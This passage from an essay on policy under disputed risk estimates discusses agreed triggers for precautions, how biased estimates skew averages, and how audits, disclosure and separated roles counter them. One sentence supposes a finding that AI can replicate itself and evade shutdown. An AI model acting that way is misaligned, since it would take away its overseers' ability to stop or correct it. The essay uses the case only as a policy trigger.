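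An adaptive policy therefore needs a trigger, an observation that commits the decision-maker to a further step. People who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree on a trigger. If a precaution is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.5%, the median skeptic in the AI debate would refuse to act now but would agree to act after a finding that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown. The skeptic would also expect that they will probably never have to act on the commitment, since they think the finding is unlikely. The concerned participants think the precaution is already justified, so they would get less than they wanted, but they would no longer have to win the argument after the finding.

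Officials should define the trigger before they need it. A rule grounding the shuttle after any erosion of the rocket seals, until engineers had explained it, would have applied well before Challenger. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled some of the AI cruxes without clearly meeting their conditions, so a workable trigger would also specify who judges partial cases and what happens if the judges can't agree.

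Triggers are much less useful when the first clear sign is the disaster itself. They also fail when the response takes longer than the warning time. An insurer that waited for evidence about its 1,000-year loss would in effect be acting on the low estimate.

### When incentives cause the spread

All of these methods assume that the estimates are honest attempts to measure the risk. If someone has chosen a number to influence the decision, combining it with the others biases the result. Suppose the honest estimate is 1% and an interested party reports 0.01%. An equal-weight average gives about 0.5%, half the honest estimate. Maxmin would ignore this low report, but a party that wanted a high answer could sway the decision by getting just one alarming model included.

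The better response is to find out how the analyst arrived at the number. An auditor can rerun the calculation, check the inputs and ask for results on a standard case, as Florida does with hurricane models. Comparing reports on the same borrower similarly exposed differences among banks. For rare disasters, an auditor can show that an analyst departed from the stated method or treated similar cases differently, but usually can't show which probability is right.

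Disclosure helps prevent selective reporting, which an audit of one model could miss. An insurer that ran all four Texas models and reported only the lowest 100-year loss would show $5.0 billion, and readers could not tell that another model gave $7.2 billion. The insurer should have to disclose every model it ran, who paid for the work and why it rejected the models it did not report.

Separating roles removes some of the temptation in advance, as the Texas rule on reinsurance does. With the confidence approach, scientists could rank the models and set the boundaries between confidence levels without knowing the resulting prices, and a board could fix the level it requires before seeing the prices. People whose bonuses depend on the price should not do either job.
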